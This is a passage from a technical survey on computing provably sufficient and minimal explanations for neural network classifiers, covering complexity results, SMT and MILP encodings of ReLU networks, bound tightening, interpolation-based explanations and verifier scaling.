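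The number of rounds can grow exponentially. Take an image of 20 white pixels and a classifier that returns positive when the pixel values add up to at least 10. Any ten pixels form a minimum explanation, and deletion search finds one in 20 checks. The hitting-set algorithm must rule out every set of nine pixels before it can return a set of ten. Each counterexample has a total below 10, so it leaves at most nine pixels white and rules out at most one set of nine. There are 167,960 such sets, so the algorithm needs at least that many counterexamples. For 784 pixels and a threshold of 392, it would need more than 10²³⁴.

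This classifier is a perceptron, so the greedy method can use its weights to explain it almost immediately. The hitting-set algorithm uses only the answers to its checks and can prove that a set is smallest only by ruling out every smaller set. Step 1 is itself NP-hard, and the list it works on grows with every round. Ignatiev and colleagues describe subset-minimal explanations as the more relevant goal in practice because of how much computation it takes to find minimum ones.

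### Settling for a nearly smallest set

A set of 12 pixels would often be as useful as a minimum of 10, so an approximation might be good enough. The trivial approximation returns all n pixels, which is at most n times the minimum unless the minimum is zero. For shortest implicants of logical formulas, Umans (1999) proved in *On the Complexity and Inapproximability of Shortest Implicant Problems* that trivial approximations are optimal up to lower-order terms. For Shortest Implicant Core, Dick and Umans report that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate the shortest length within a factor of nᶜ for any constant c below 1, where n is now the size of the input.

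A weaker form of this result holds for ReLU networks, by the copying trick. With one more copy than there are literals in X, the minimum explanation has exactly as many pixels as the shortest implicant within X. The copies can square the size of the problem, so for a network with n pixels the hardness holds for any c below ½.

The approximation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, not merely NP-hard, so it would remain hard even if sufficiency checks took no time. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect, no polynomial-time rule for choosing deletion search's traversal order, even one that can run extra checks instantly, can guarantee a result within such a factor of the minimum on every network. Good orders may still give small explanations on the networks and images that people use.

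### Allowing a small chance of failure

The guarantee can also be relaxed. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) call a set of pixels δ-relevant if the class stays the same with probability at least δ when those pixels are fixed and each of the others is set to black or white by a fair coin flip. For the image (1, 1, 1), pixel 2 is not a sufficient explanation, but it is 0.75-relevant because three of its four black-and-white completions are positive.

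Their main reason for the change is that full sufficiency is too strict for images. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering one small region, so an explanation that is sufficient over the whole domain has to cover much of the image, however small the object is. But a δ-relevant set offers no protection against an attacker, who does not choose pixels at random. The completions that count towards δ mostly look like random noise around the fixed pixels.

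Although the sets get smaller, finding the smallest one exactly gets harder. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k pixels exists is complete for the class NP^PP. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible outcomes have some property. It is needed here because one counterexample is no longer enough to reject a set; the check depends on how many there are. NP^PP contains all of Σ₂ᵖ, and complexity theorists believe it is larger. The proof is for circuits of logic gates, which ReLU networks of similar size can imitate.

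Exact counting matters only when the true probability is very close to δ. Suppose we want to accept every set whose probability is at least δ and reject every set below δ − γ, and either answer is acceptable in between. Then we can run the network on (2 ln 3)/γ² random completions and accept the set if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them keep the class. This gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. For γ = 0.05 it takes 879 runs, regardless of image size, and about 11,000 runs reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

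This tolerance γ makes a set quick to check, but finding the smallest δ-relevant set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its size to within a factor of nᶜ for any c below 1, even with the tolerance.

Deletion search loses its guarantee too, because fixing another pixel can lower the probability. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the image is (1, 0, 0), which the three-pixel network also classifies as positive. A search in the order 1, 2, 3 first tries to free pixel 1. With pixels 2 and 3 fixed at black, the class depends on pixel 1 alone and is positive with probability 0.5, so pixel 1 stays fixed. The search then frees pixels 2 and 3 and ends with {1}. But the empty set is good enough, since five of the eight black-and-white images are positive, which gives a probability of 0.625. Pixel 1 could therefore be freed after the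 other two even though it could not be freed before them, which can never happen with sufficient explanations.

Allowing δ below 1 makes an easy problem hard for decision trees. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) cites a proof that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can then find even subset-minimal δ-relevant sets for trees.

### A tractable case: linear models

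Subercaseaux and colleagues use a linear model (also called a perceptron) with 1,000 binary features to show how much smaller a probabilistic explanation can be. One feature has weight 1,000, the other 999 have weight 1, and the class is positive if the total is at least 1,250. If every feature is 1, a minimum sufficient explanation consists of the heavy feature and any 250 others. If only the heavy feature is fixed and the rest are set by coin toss, the class stays positive with probability above 0.999999, because 999 tosses almost never give fewer than 250 heads.

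The size of the smallest set can depend heavily on δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two different values of δ, however close, there are linear models with n features for which the smallest sets at the two values differ in size by a factor of almost √n.

Finding the exact minimum is hard even for these models, because computing the probability exactly is a hard counting problem. Unusually, the stronger guarantee is easier to compute here, since a minimum *sufficient* explanation of a linear model takes only polynomial time. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the problem by picking a threshold at random from a narrow interval around δ and looking for a smallest set that meets it. Their algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each one supports the decision, because the top k features are always the best choice of k. A binary search then finds the smallest k for which the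 top k features reach the threshold, with each probability estimated by sampling. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten estimates.

Picking the threshold at random matters because sampling is unreliable only when the true probability is almost equal to the threshold, and a random threshold is unlikely to fall that close. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in the inverses of the interval's width and the permitted failure probability. Someone who must not go below δ, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan, can place the whole interval above δ.

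The ranking works because each feature of a linear model contributes separately to the total. For decision trees, Subercaseaux and colleagues adapt a theorem by Kozachinskiy to show that varying δ doesn't help. Unless problems like 3-SAT can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time, any polynomial-time method that keeps the probability within the interval will sometimes return sets nᶜ times larger than necessary, for any c below 1. Neural networks can imitate decision trees, so the task is hard for them too.

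## How SMT and MILP solvers encode a network, and which does better

Deletion search leaves its hardest step, the sufficiency check, to a solver. General-purpose solvers accept constraints on numbers, not neural networks, so a program must first translate the network, the allowed ranges, the fixed pixels and the requirement that the class change into such constraints. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe this scheme as common to logic-based explanation methods in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. If the constraints are unsatisfiable, the fixed pixels are a sufficient explanation.

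Most of the translation is routine, because a weighted sum is already a linear equation. Ignatiev and colleagues leave out the softmax layer that many classifiers end with, since it turns scores into probabilities without changing which one is highest. The difficult parts involve a choice between cases. Each ReLU is either off or on. The condition that the class changes also involves a choice, because the class of an image of a 3 counts as changed if any one of the nine other digits scores at least as high. SMT and MILP solvers differ mainly in how they handle these choices.

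In the three-pixel network, let h be the input of the ReLU and y its output. The constraints are

0 ≤ x₁, x₂, x₃ ≤ 1

h = x₂ + x₃ − 1

y = ReLU(h)

x₁ + y − 0.5 ≤ 0.

The last line requires the class to change, because the positive class needs a score above 0. For the image (1, 1, 1), adding x₁ = 1 gives the check for {1}, and adding x₂ = 1 instead gives the check for {2}. Only the line y = ReLU(h) still needs translating.

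### SMT: a logical search and an arithmetic solver

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver accepts "and", "or" and "not" between linear inequalities, so it can take the ReLU as it is:

(h ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (h ≥ 0 and y = h).

In an SMT solver, a logical search engine picks one case for every "or". An arithmetic solver then tests whether the linear constraints in the chosen cases have a common solution, usually with the simplex method for linear programming. If they have none, it returns a group of constraints that conflict, and the search engine never tries that combination again. A conflict that involves only 3 of 20 ReLUs rules out 2¹⁷ = 131,072 on/off patterns at once. Marques-Silva credits learning from conflicts for the success of propositional logic solvers.

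For {1}, setting x₁ = 1 turns the last constraint into y ≤ −0.5. The off case requires y = 0 and the on case requires y = h ≥ 0, so neither case can hold and {1} is sufficient. For {2}, setting x₂ = 1 gives h = x₃. The off case then forces x₃ and y to 0 and leaves the condition x₁ ≤ 0.5, which x₁ = 0 satisfies. The solver returns the counterexample (0, 1, 0), so {2} is not sufficient.

A general-purpose SMT solver may choose a case for every ReLU even when the choice makes no difference. The Reluplex solver of Katz and colleagues postpones these choices. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it extends the simplex method so that a ReLU's output can temporarily be wrong for its input, and it repairs these errors as it goes. In the check for {2}, it might begin with the image (0, 1, 1), h = 1 and y = 0. These values satisfy every linear constraint, but ReLU(1) is 1, not 0. Lowering h to 0 repairs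 this and also lowers x₃ to 0, which gives the counterexample (0, 1, 0) without a case split. The check for {1} needs no case split either, because the bound y ≥ 0 holds in both cases and contradicts y ≤ −0.5.

Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs do not resolve it, but in the worst case it still has to split every ReLU. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, the best-known successor to Reluplex, which began as a re-implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine.

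### MILP: switches that must be 0 or 1

A MILP solver has no "or", but it can require some variables to be whole numbers, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 can act as a switch. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give each ReLU a switch z and an extra variable t:

h = y − t, with y ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0

if z = 0, then t ≤ 0.

Here y is the positive part of h and t is the negative part. If h is −0.4, then y should be 0 and t should be 0.4. Without the switch, y = 0.6 and t = 1 would also satisfy the equation, so the solver could use ReLU outputs that the network never produces. The switch prevents this by forcing either y or t to be 0. Modern MILP solvers accept such if-then rules, known as indicator constraints, and may convert them into ordinary inequalities internally.

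Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the inequalities out directly. Their encoding needs no t, but it does need numbers l and u such that h always lies between them. With a switch a that is 1 when the ReLU is on, the constraints are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ h

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ h − l · (1 − a).

When a is 0, the third line forces y to 0, and the fourth has no effect because h − l is never negative. When a is 1, the fourth line forces y down to h, and the third has no effect because y never exceeds u. Such encodings are called "big-M", after the large constant M that traditionally cancels a constraint when its switch is in the other position. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is stable and needs no switch.

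The same device expresses a change of class. In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) give every rival class a switch and require at least one switch to be 1. Any class whose switch is 1 must score at least as high as the predicted class. A tie therefore counts as a change, which is the cautious choice.

In the three-pixel network, h lies between −1 and 1, so the upper limits on y become y ≤ a and y ≤ x₂ + x₃ − a. A MILP solver can also minimise, so we can use it to find the lowest score. With x₁ = 1 the minimum is 0.5, because y cannot be negative, so {1} is sufficient. With x₂ = 1 the minimum is −0.5, at (0, 1, 0), so {2} is not sufficient. The indicator encoding gives the same two minima.

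### Relaxation, branching and the value of tight bounds

A MILP solver uses *branch and bound*, which starts by letting each switch take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. This gives a linear program, the *linear relaxation*, which is quick to solve. Every solution the original problem allows is also allowed in the relaxation, so the relaxed minimum can't be higher than the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is above 0 in a sufficiency check for a positive class, the set is sufficient and the solver can stop. If every switch in the relaxed solution is 0 or 1, that solution also solves the original problem. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional switch, creates one subproblem with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1, and relaxes each in turn. It discards any branch whose bound rules out a counterexample.

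Neither {1} nor {2} needed branching, because a counterexample to the positive class needs a low ReLU output and the lower limits on y do not involve the switch. Branching matters when a counterexample needs a *high* output. For example, the black image (0, 0, 0) has score −0.5 and so belongs to the negative class. If pixels 1 and 3 are fixed, the input of the ReLU is x₂ − 1, which never exceeds 0, so the score stays at −0.5 and {1, 3} is sufficient. How easily a solver can prove this depends on l and u.

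| Bounds given for h | Highest relaxed y | Highest relaxed score | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | has to branch |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | stops, since a counterexample needs a score above 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | needs no switch |

With the loosest bounds, setting a to 0.5 permits an output of 1 from a ReLU that always outputs 0. Branching corrects this error because a = 0 forces y to 0 and a = 1 forces y to equal h. Branching on one ReLU takes two more linear programs, but with 50 loosely bounded ReLUs the tree could have up to 2⁵⁰ leaves.

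Solvers can compute their own bounds, but Fischetti and Jo found these inaccurate and computed better ones in advance. They worked through the network layer by layer. For each unit, they kept only the layers before it and ran the MILP solver twice, once to maximize y and once to maximize t. They used the results to tighten the problems for later layers. To measure the benefit, they had the commercial solver CPLEX find the smallest total change to an MNIST image that makes a network mistake its digit for a chosen other digit. They limited each run to 300 seconds and counted unfinished runs as taking 300 seconds.

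| Hidden ReLUs | Solved with the solver's own bounds | Solved with tight bounds | Mean time, own bounds | Mean time, tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in 3 layers | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 in 6 layers | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 in 4 layers | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 in 5 layers | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 in 5 layers | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

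The times exclude the preparation, which was allowed up to five minutes per bound but is done only once per network. Pixels could take any value from black to white, as in a whole-domain explanation. Even with tight bounds, CPLEX failed on a third of the images for a network with 70 hidden ReLUs.

Tjeng and colleagues save time by first computing a rough range for each ReLU input with interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst case of every term separately. They then use linear programming to tighten the range only for ReLUs that are still unstable, because a tighter range wouldn't change the encoding of a stable one. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, trained to resist changes of up to ε = 0.1, a robustness check took 3.52 seconds on average, of which the main search took only 0.08. In most cases the search needed no branching.

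The short solving time depended heavily on ε. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only those within ε of the original, the average time rose to 58 seconds, on top of an hour of preparation, and the search visited about 650 nodes per image instead of two. A whole-domain explanation has no ε limit, so it should be much harder for a MILP solver to compute than a distance-restricted one. Tjeng and colleagues could also verify a network with over 100,000 ReLUs because most of them were stable at small ε.

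### The first direct comparison

Tjeng and colleagues also compared their MILP verifier with Reluplex on finding the closest adversarial example, and found it 100 to 1,000 times faster. Computing an explanation is a different task, which requires hundreds of related checks in a row. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two kinds of solver on that task. They used the Fischetti–Jo encoding for both, with CPLEX as the MILP solver and Yices2, the fastest of the four SMT solvers they tried, as the SMT solver.

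Their main tests used 12 tabular datasets, mostly medical, with 9 to 32 features, and networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Each method had 30 minutes per dataset to explain all the samples. The table gives averages per explanation for half the datasets, and a dash means the method did not finish.

| Dataset (features) | Subset-minimal size | SMT | MILP | Minimum size | SMT | MILP |
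|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.65 s | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 2.18 s | 0.41 s |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 3.32 s | 0.32 s | 7.89 | – | 5.14 s |
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.04 s | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.30 s | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.07 s | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 4.07 s | 2.89 s |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 0.13 s | 0.07 s | 6.44 | 1.61 s | 0.67 s |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | 5.08 s | 0.85 s | – | – | – |

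In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, MILP had the lower average time for subset-minimal explanations on ten of the twelve datasets, and SMT had the lower average on the other two. Their statement that MILP was consistently faster is therefore slightly too strong. The gap is much clearer in the worst cases. On cleve, the slowest explanation took the SMT solver 61 seconds and the MILP solver 0.6 seconds. For minimum explanations, the MILP solver finished nine datasets and the SMT solver finished seven.

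On the nine datasets in the experiment where both kinds of explanation are available, subset-minimal explanations contain about 58% of the features on average and minimum explanations about 53%. Minimum explanations are between 2% and 24% smaller, depending on the dataset, and take up to about 50 times as long to compute with the MILP solver. No dataset shows a gap as large as in the artificial example, where deletion search returned 78 pixels instead of one, but these datasets have at most 32 features, which limits how large the gap can be.

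MNIST was far harder, even though Ignatiev and colleagues simplified the task to telling two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, and used one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. The MILP solver took 52.86 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 checks. None of the SMT solvers found an explanation within an hour, and neither the MILP solver nor the SMT solvers found a minimum explanation in that time.

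The explanations found were large, averaging 64% of the pixels, or about 500. Because the search went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed pixels at the top of the image and kept those at the bottom fixed. Searching from the edges towards the centre produced more sensible-looking explanations, but no order made the explanation of a 1 follow the shape of the digit. Many handwritten 1s fit inside the outline of a 3, so some of the black pixels around the 1 have to stay fixed to rule out a 3.

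This result counts against general-purpose SMT solvers more than against SMT as such. Ignatiev and colleagues did not test Reluplex or other specialised tools, because deletion search needs a solver that can add and remove constraints cheaply between checks. The MILP solver has a weakness of its own that running times do not reveal. SMT solvers for linear arithmetic normally compute with exact fractions, whereas CPLEX uses floating-point numbers and tolerates tiny violations of each constraint. If M is 10,000, a switch that sits at 0.000001 instead of 0 can let through an output of 0.01. So a MILP "proof" of sufficiency holds only up to rounding error. (Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, for speed.)

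### Which MILP encoding?

Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints partly to avoid computing bounds. Carvalho and colleagues compared these constraints with the big-M encoding for finding explanations, and computed tight bounds for both. They tested both encodings on 12 tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each hidden ReLU, the big-M encoding uses one fewer variable and four constraints instead of five.

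The smaller encoding was up to 18% faster to build, including the time to compute bounds, and up to 16% faster overall. It made little difference to the time needed to compute explanations. Indicator constraints had the lower average time on seven datasets and big-M on three, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between samples. On the voting dataset, big-M computed explanations 8% to 41% faster for networks with one hidden layer, but this advantage disappeared with a second hidden layer.

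A program builds the encoding once per network and reuses it for every image, so the time saved in building matters less with each further explanation. The similar search times are not very surprising, since solvers can turn indicator constraints into big-M inequalities themselves, and both versions here had tight bounds. Tightening the bounds is more worthwhile than choosing between the two encodings. In Fischetti and Jo's tests, it cut the average time on one network by a factor of 13.

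### An SMT encoding with a different question

*Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) encoded a complete MNIST network, with 32 hidden ReLUs and all ten digits, for Z3, an SMT solver that can also minimise. With a limit of 60 minutes per image, Z3 solved 34 of 100 images, according to the detailed results in the appendix (the main text gives 41). The average time was 36 minutes, and Z3 solved no images of a 0 or a 3.

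Z3 had a different problem to solve here, so this is not clear evidence of progress over the earlier hour without a single result. Sahoo and colleagues look for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class when all the other pixels are black. This is a masking test, so the sets it finds are not guaranteed to be sufficient. In the three-pixel network, {1} and {2, 3} pass this test for the image (1, 1, 1) and are also sufficient, but only because black is the worst value for every pixel there. Real networks rarely have a single worst value for all pixels. Even on this problem, which doesn't require reasoning about all completions of a set, Z3 ran out of time on most images.

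Sahoo and colleagues handle larger networks by encoding only the first layer. They use gradients to pick the first-layer neurons that matter most for the prediction, then have Z3 find the smallest set of pixels that keeps those neurons active. This works on photographs and a network with 1,000 classes, where the sets cover about 17% of the image. But because the constraints omit the later layers, they do not even ensure that the masked image keeps its class.

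### Space explanations: reading the proof

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, run a single SMT check with every pixel fixed, rather than one check per pixel. The result is known in advance, because the network assigns only one class to the image. They run the check to get the solver's proof that the class cannot change, because that proof may use much less than the exact value of every pixel.

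*Craig interpolation* extracts this. Suppose two sets of constraints, A and B, contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that A and B share. Here A fixes the pixels, and B contains the network, the allowed ranges and the requirement that the class change. The interpolant is therefore a condition on the pixels. The image being explained meets this condition, and every allowed image that meets it has the same class.

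For the image (1, 1, 1), one proof uses y ≥ 0, so the score is at least x₁ − 0.5, which gives the interpolant x₁ > 0.5. Another proof uses y ≥ h, which gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. Each condition guarantees the positive class. The explanation {1} covers only images in which pixel 1 is exactly 1, whereas x₁ > 0.5 covers half of all images. The condition on the sum lets a bright pixel make up for a dark one, which no set of fixed pixels can express. It therefore covers images such as (0.4, 0.9, 0.4), which neither {1} nor {2, 3} covers.

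Labbaf and colleagues report an average of 0.04 seconds per explanation for a heart-attack classifier with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons. On the same network, explanations that fix features took 13 solver calls and 0.08 seconds. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, a space explanation took about 10 seconds. With every pixel fixed, the solver has no counterexample to search for, so this is consistent with the hardness results.

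A space explanation is sound, but it has no counterpart to minimality, and its size depends on the interpolation algorithm. The most cautious algorithm returned only the original image. Three others returned 51 inequalities on average for the heart-attack network and 209 for MNIST. These averages equal the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1 and 200 + 9), which suggests that the formulas largely describe which neurons are on or off around the image. Removing redundant inequalities shortened the heart-attack formulas from 51 to about 4, but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On MNIST the simplification timed out.

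### Guiding the solver with the image's own on/off pattern

Space explanations became slow to compute on deep networks. When every pixel is fixed, running the network once shows which ReLUs are on, but a general-purpose solver doesn't necessarily work forwards from the pixels and may try the on and off cases in any order. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to give the solver this information.

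With *guiding*, the solver goes layer by layer and first tries the case that each ReLU is in on the image. This changes only the order of the search, so the encoding still describes the whole network. *Fixing* removes the other case from the encoding, which leaves the solver fewer choices or none. The encoding is then correct only for inputs that keep the fixed ReLUs in the same states, so Kolárik and colleagues add this condition to the explanation and prove that the result is sound for the original network.

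In the three-pixel network, the ReLU is on for the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing it in that state replaces y = ReLU(h) with y = h, and the explanation becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5 together with x₂ + x₃ > 1. The second condition excludes (1, 0.5, 0.4), which the network also classifies as positive. Fixing every ReLU therefore limits the explanation to one linear piece of the network.

Kolárik and colleagues also tried a hybrid. It finds an adversarial example near the image, fixes the ReLUs that are in the same state for both inputs, and leaves the rest free. They tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons on MNIST, small colour photographs and traffic signs, with a limit of 10 or 15 minutes per explanation. The unguided encoding never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone was much faster, and the hybrid was usually the best or second-best method. Fixing every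 ReLU did best on traffic signs but ran into timeouts on the deeper networks for MNIST and the colour photographs.

On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the explanations with every ReLU fixed covered all those from guiding alone, although one might expect fixing to give narrower explanations. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises better from simpler constraints. It may also be that the unrestricted proofs seldom leave the linear piece around the image, so fixing gives up little.

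On image data, these methods were also much faster than VeriX, a tool that uses Marabou to decide pixel by pixel which ones to keep. But VeriX returns a set of pixels, while the guided methods return a formula that can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. Kolárik and colleagues show what such a formula permits by computing an image that satisfies it with its pixels as dark as possible, which takes a few seconds. Neither they nor Labbaf and colleagues compared their methods with a MILP solver, so the 2019 finding still holds that MILP is the better choice among general-purpose solvers for deletion search.

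## Why exact solving breaks down on images

The MILP solver explained MNIST digits in under a minute for networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. A larger image requires more checks and a larger network makes each one slower, so the two effects multiply. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) both list their dependence on verifiers as a limitation, because verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

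### One check per pixel, one after another

With a limit of 60 seconds per check, the 784 checks for an MNIST digit take up to about 13 hours. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 checks, which take about 14 hours at one second each and about 35 days at 60 seconds each.

Deletion search has to check an image's pixels one after another, because whether it can free a pixel depends on which others are already free. Ten computers can therefore process ten images at once, but splitting one image's pixels among them would not make the search ten times faster.

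The remaining option is to make each check faster, which depends partly on the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of search branches at the same time. De Palma and colleagues use a verifier that processes up to 2,000 subproblems at once. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that Marabou, the solver many explanation tools use, runs only on ordinary processors (CPUs). MILP solvers normally run on CPUs too.

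Labbaf and colleagues measured how the running time of VeriX, which uses Marabou, changes with image size. They resized MNIST digits from 10 by 10 pixels up to 50 by 50, which raises the number of checks from 100 to 2,500. To limit timeouts, they used a network with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The running time rose with image size, while adding layers in a separate test increased it only moderately.

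### Why later checks are harder

Deletion search starts with every pixel fixed, so every ReLU is stable. Each freed pixel then widens the range of inputs that a ReLU can receive. Suppose a first-layer ReLU has input 1 on the original image and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on every pixel. At ε = 0.25, freeing a pixel lowers the smallest possible input by at most 0.025, so the ReLU must stay on until more than 40 pixels are free. If freed pixels can take any value in their domain, each can lower the input by up to 0.1, so 11 may be enough to make the ReLU unstable. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) note in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that almost all ReLUs are unstable when inputs are not confined to a narrow neighbourhood.

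Unstable ReLUs make a property harder to verify even if the network computes exactly the same function. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark built on this fact in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It uses a program called ReluSplitter, which makes some of a network's stable ReLUs unstable without changing the network's outputs.

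Freeing pixels also loosens the bounds on each neuron. Take two inputs p and q that can each vary between −r and r, and a neuron that computes

ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q).

Each ReLU can reach 2r by itself, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4r. But the first ReLU reaches 2r only if q = r, and the second only if q = −r, so they can't both reach it at once. The true maximum is 2r. The bound is therefore too high by 2r, an error that grows with the range of the inputs and carries into the next layer. Wider bounds leave a solver with more ReLUs to branch on. They also loosen the linear relaxation of each ReLU, so the solver can discard fewer branches.

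Checks tend to be hardest when the allowed perturbation is almost large enough to produce a counterexample. For one MNIST image and a network with 3,000 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues' MILP calls took an average of 1.4 seconds at ε = 0.035 and 44.6 seconds at ε = 0.1. The network misclassifies some perturbed version of this image at an ε of about 0.11.

Deletion search keeps producing checks of this kind. It frees pixels for as long as the class provably stays the same, so it soon reaches a region where freeing one more pixel barely preserves or barely changes the class. A smaller ε would make the checks easier, but if the network is robust at that distance, the explanation is empty. De Palma and colleagues study networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They compute explanations at larger distances of 0.25 on MNIST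 and 8/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

### What each extra binary variable costs

*Partial MILP* uses binary variables for only a few of the unstable ReLUs and the linear relaxation for the rest. The bounds are still sound, but they may be too loose to decide the check.

To choose which ReLUs get switches, Liao and colleagues solve the full relaxation once, then score each ReLU by how far its relaxed output is from its true output and how strongly that error affects the neuron they want to bound. They repeat this for each neuron, layer by layer.

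One experiment measured how solving time grows, using an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. It computed bounds for the neurons in the third layer for one image. At most 116 ReLUs in the first two layers needed a switch.

| ReLUs with a binary switch | Time | Average width of the computed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
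| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Up to about 20 switches, the solver's heuristics keep the growth in solving time modest. From 20 to 29, the time grows by about 27% per switch. At that rate, 116 switches would take more than 10,000 years, so the growth must slow considerably. One likely reason is that the scoring puts the most important ReLUs first, and Liao and colleagues observe elsewhere that switches for irrelevant ReLUs add little time. The first 29 switches give 88% of the possible tightening in 11% of the time.

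In a later layer, partial MILP with six switches took 21 seconds to reach ranges that full MILP needed 407 seconds to match.

The advantage carries over to complete robustness checks. For the same 500-ReLU network at ε = 0.026, full MILP with a limit of 10,000 seconds proved robustness for 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Attacks had found adversarial examples for about 10%, so half the images remained undecided. Liao and colleagues then tried a hybrid that runs a fast GPU verifier for ten seconds and uses partial MILP on whatever is left. The hybrid left 13% undecided and took 46 seconds on average. At 46 seconds per check, 784 checks would still take ten hours.

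### What complete verifiers can handle now

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers a network, a region of inputs and a time limit, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with bound propagation, a fast calculation that carries upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. Ladner and colleagues report these results on image classifiers:

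| Benchmark | Network size | Average time limit | Most problems solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 224 × 224 photographs | 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| Hard problems on robustly trained networks | 7-layer convolutional networks | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

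These networks are far larger than those for which anyone can compute provably minimal explanations. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for such explanations at 20 to 60 ReLUs. Part of the gap arises because an explanation takes many checks. Each VGG-16 problem is a single check, with anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values allowed to change. A deletion search makes a check for each of the 50,176 pixels, and would take almost two years if every check used the full 20 minutes.

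The number of ReLUs also doesn't reliably predict difficulty. In tests by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled every image for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, taking two seconds on average, while half the images for the 500-ReLU network remained undecided after a limit of 2,000 seconds. The large network had been trained to be easy to verify, which lowered its accuracy to 29%.

The competition includes networks like those in the hardness proofs, which encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 of these problems, so solvers can evidently handle random formulas of this size.

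The hard problems in the last row of the table are deliberately unrepresentative. The benchmark's organisers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 5% of them. They then picked 60 problems, including 18 that had timed out. A 5% failure rate is low for a robustness study, which needs one check per image, but an explanation needs one check per pixel. If 5% of the checks for a 32 by 32 photograph timed out, the search would spend 14 hours on those 51 pixels without establishing whether they were needed. The real rate would probably be higher, since deletion search produces many borderline checks.

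GPUs matter a great deal in these results. Of the competition's 13 tools, the three that ran without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. A GPU speeds up the work within a check, but the next check still can't start until the current one finishes.

### What a timeout does to the guarantee

If the check on a pixel times out, the pixel stays fixed. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal, because only a counterexample could show that the pixel is needed, and the solver did not find one before the timeout.

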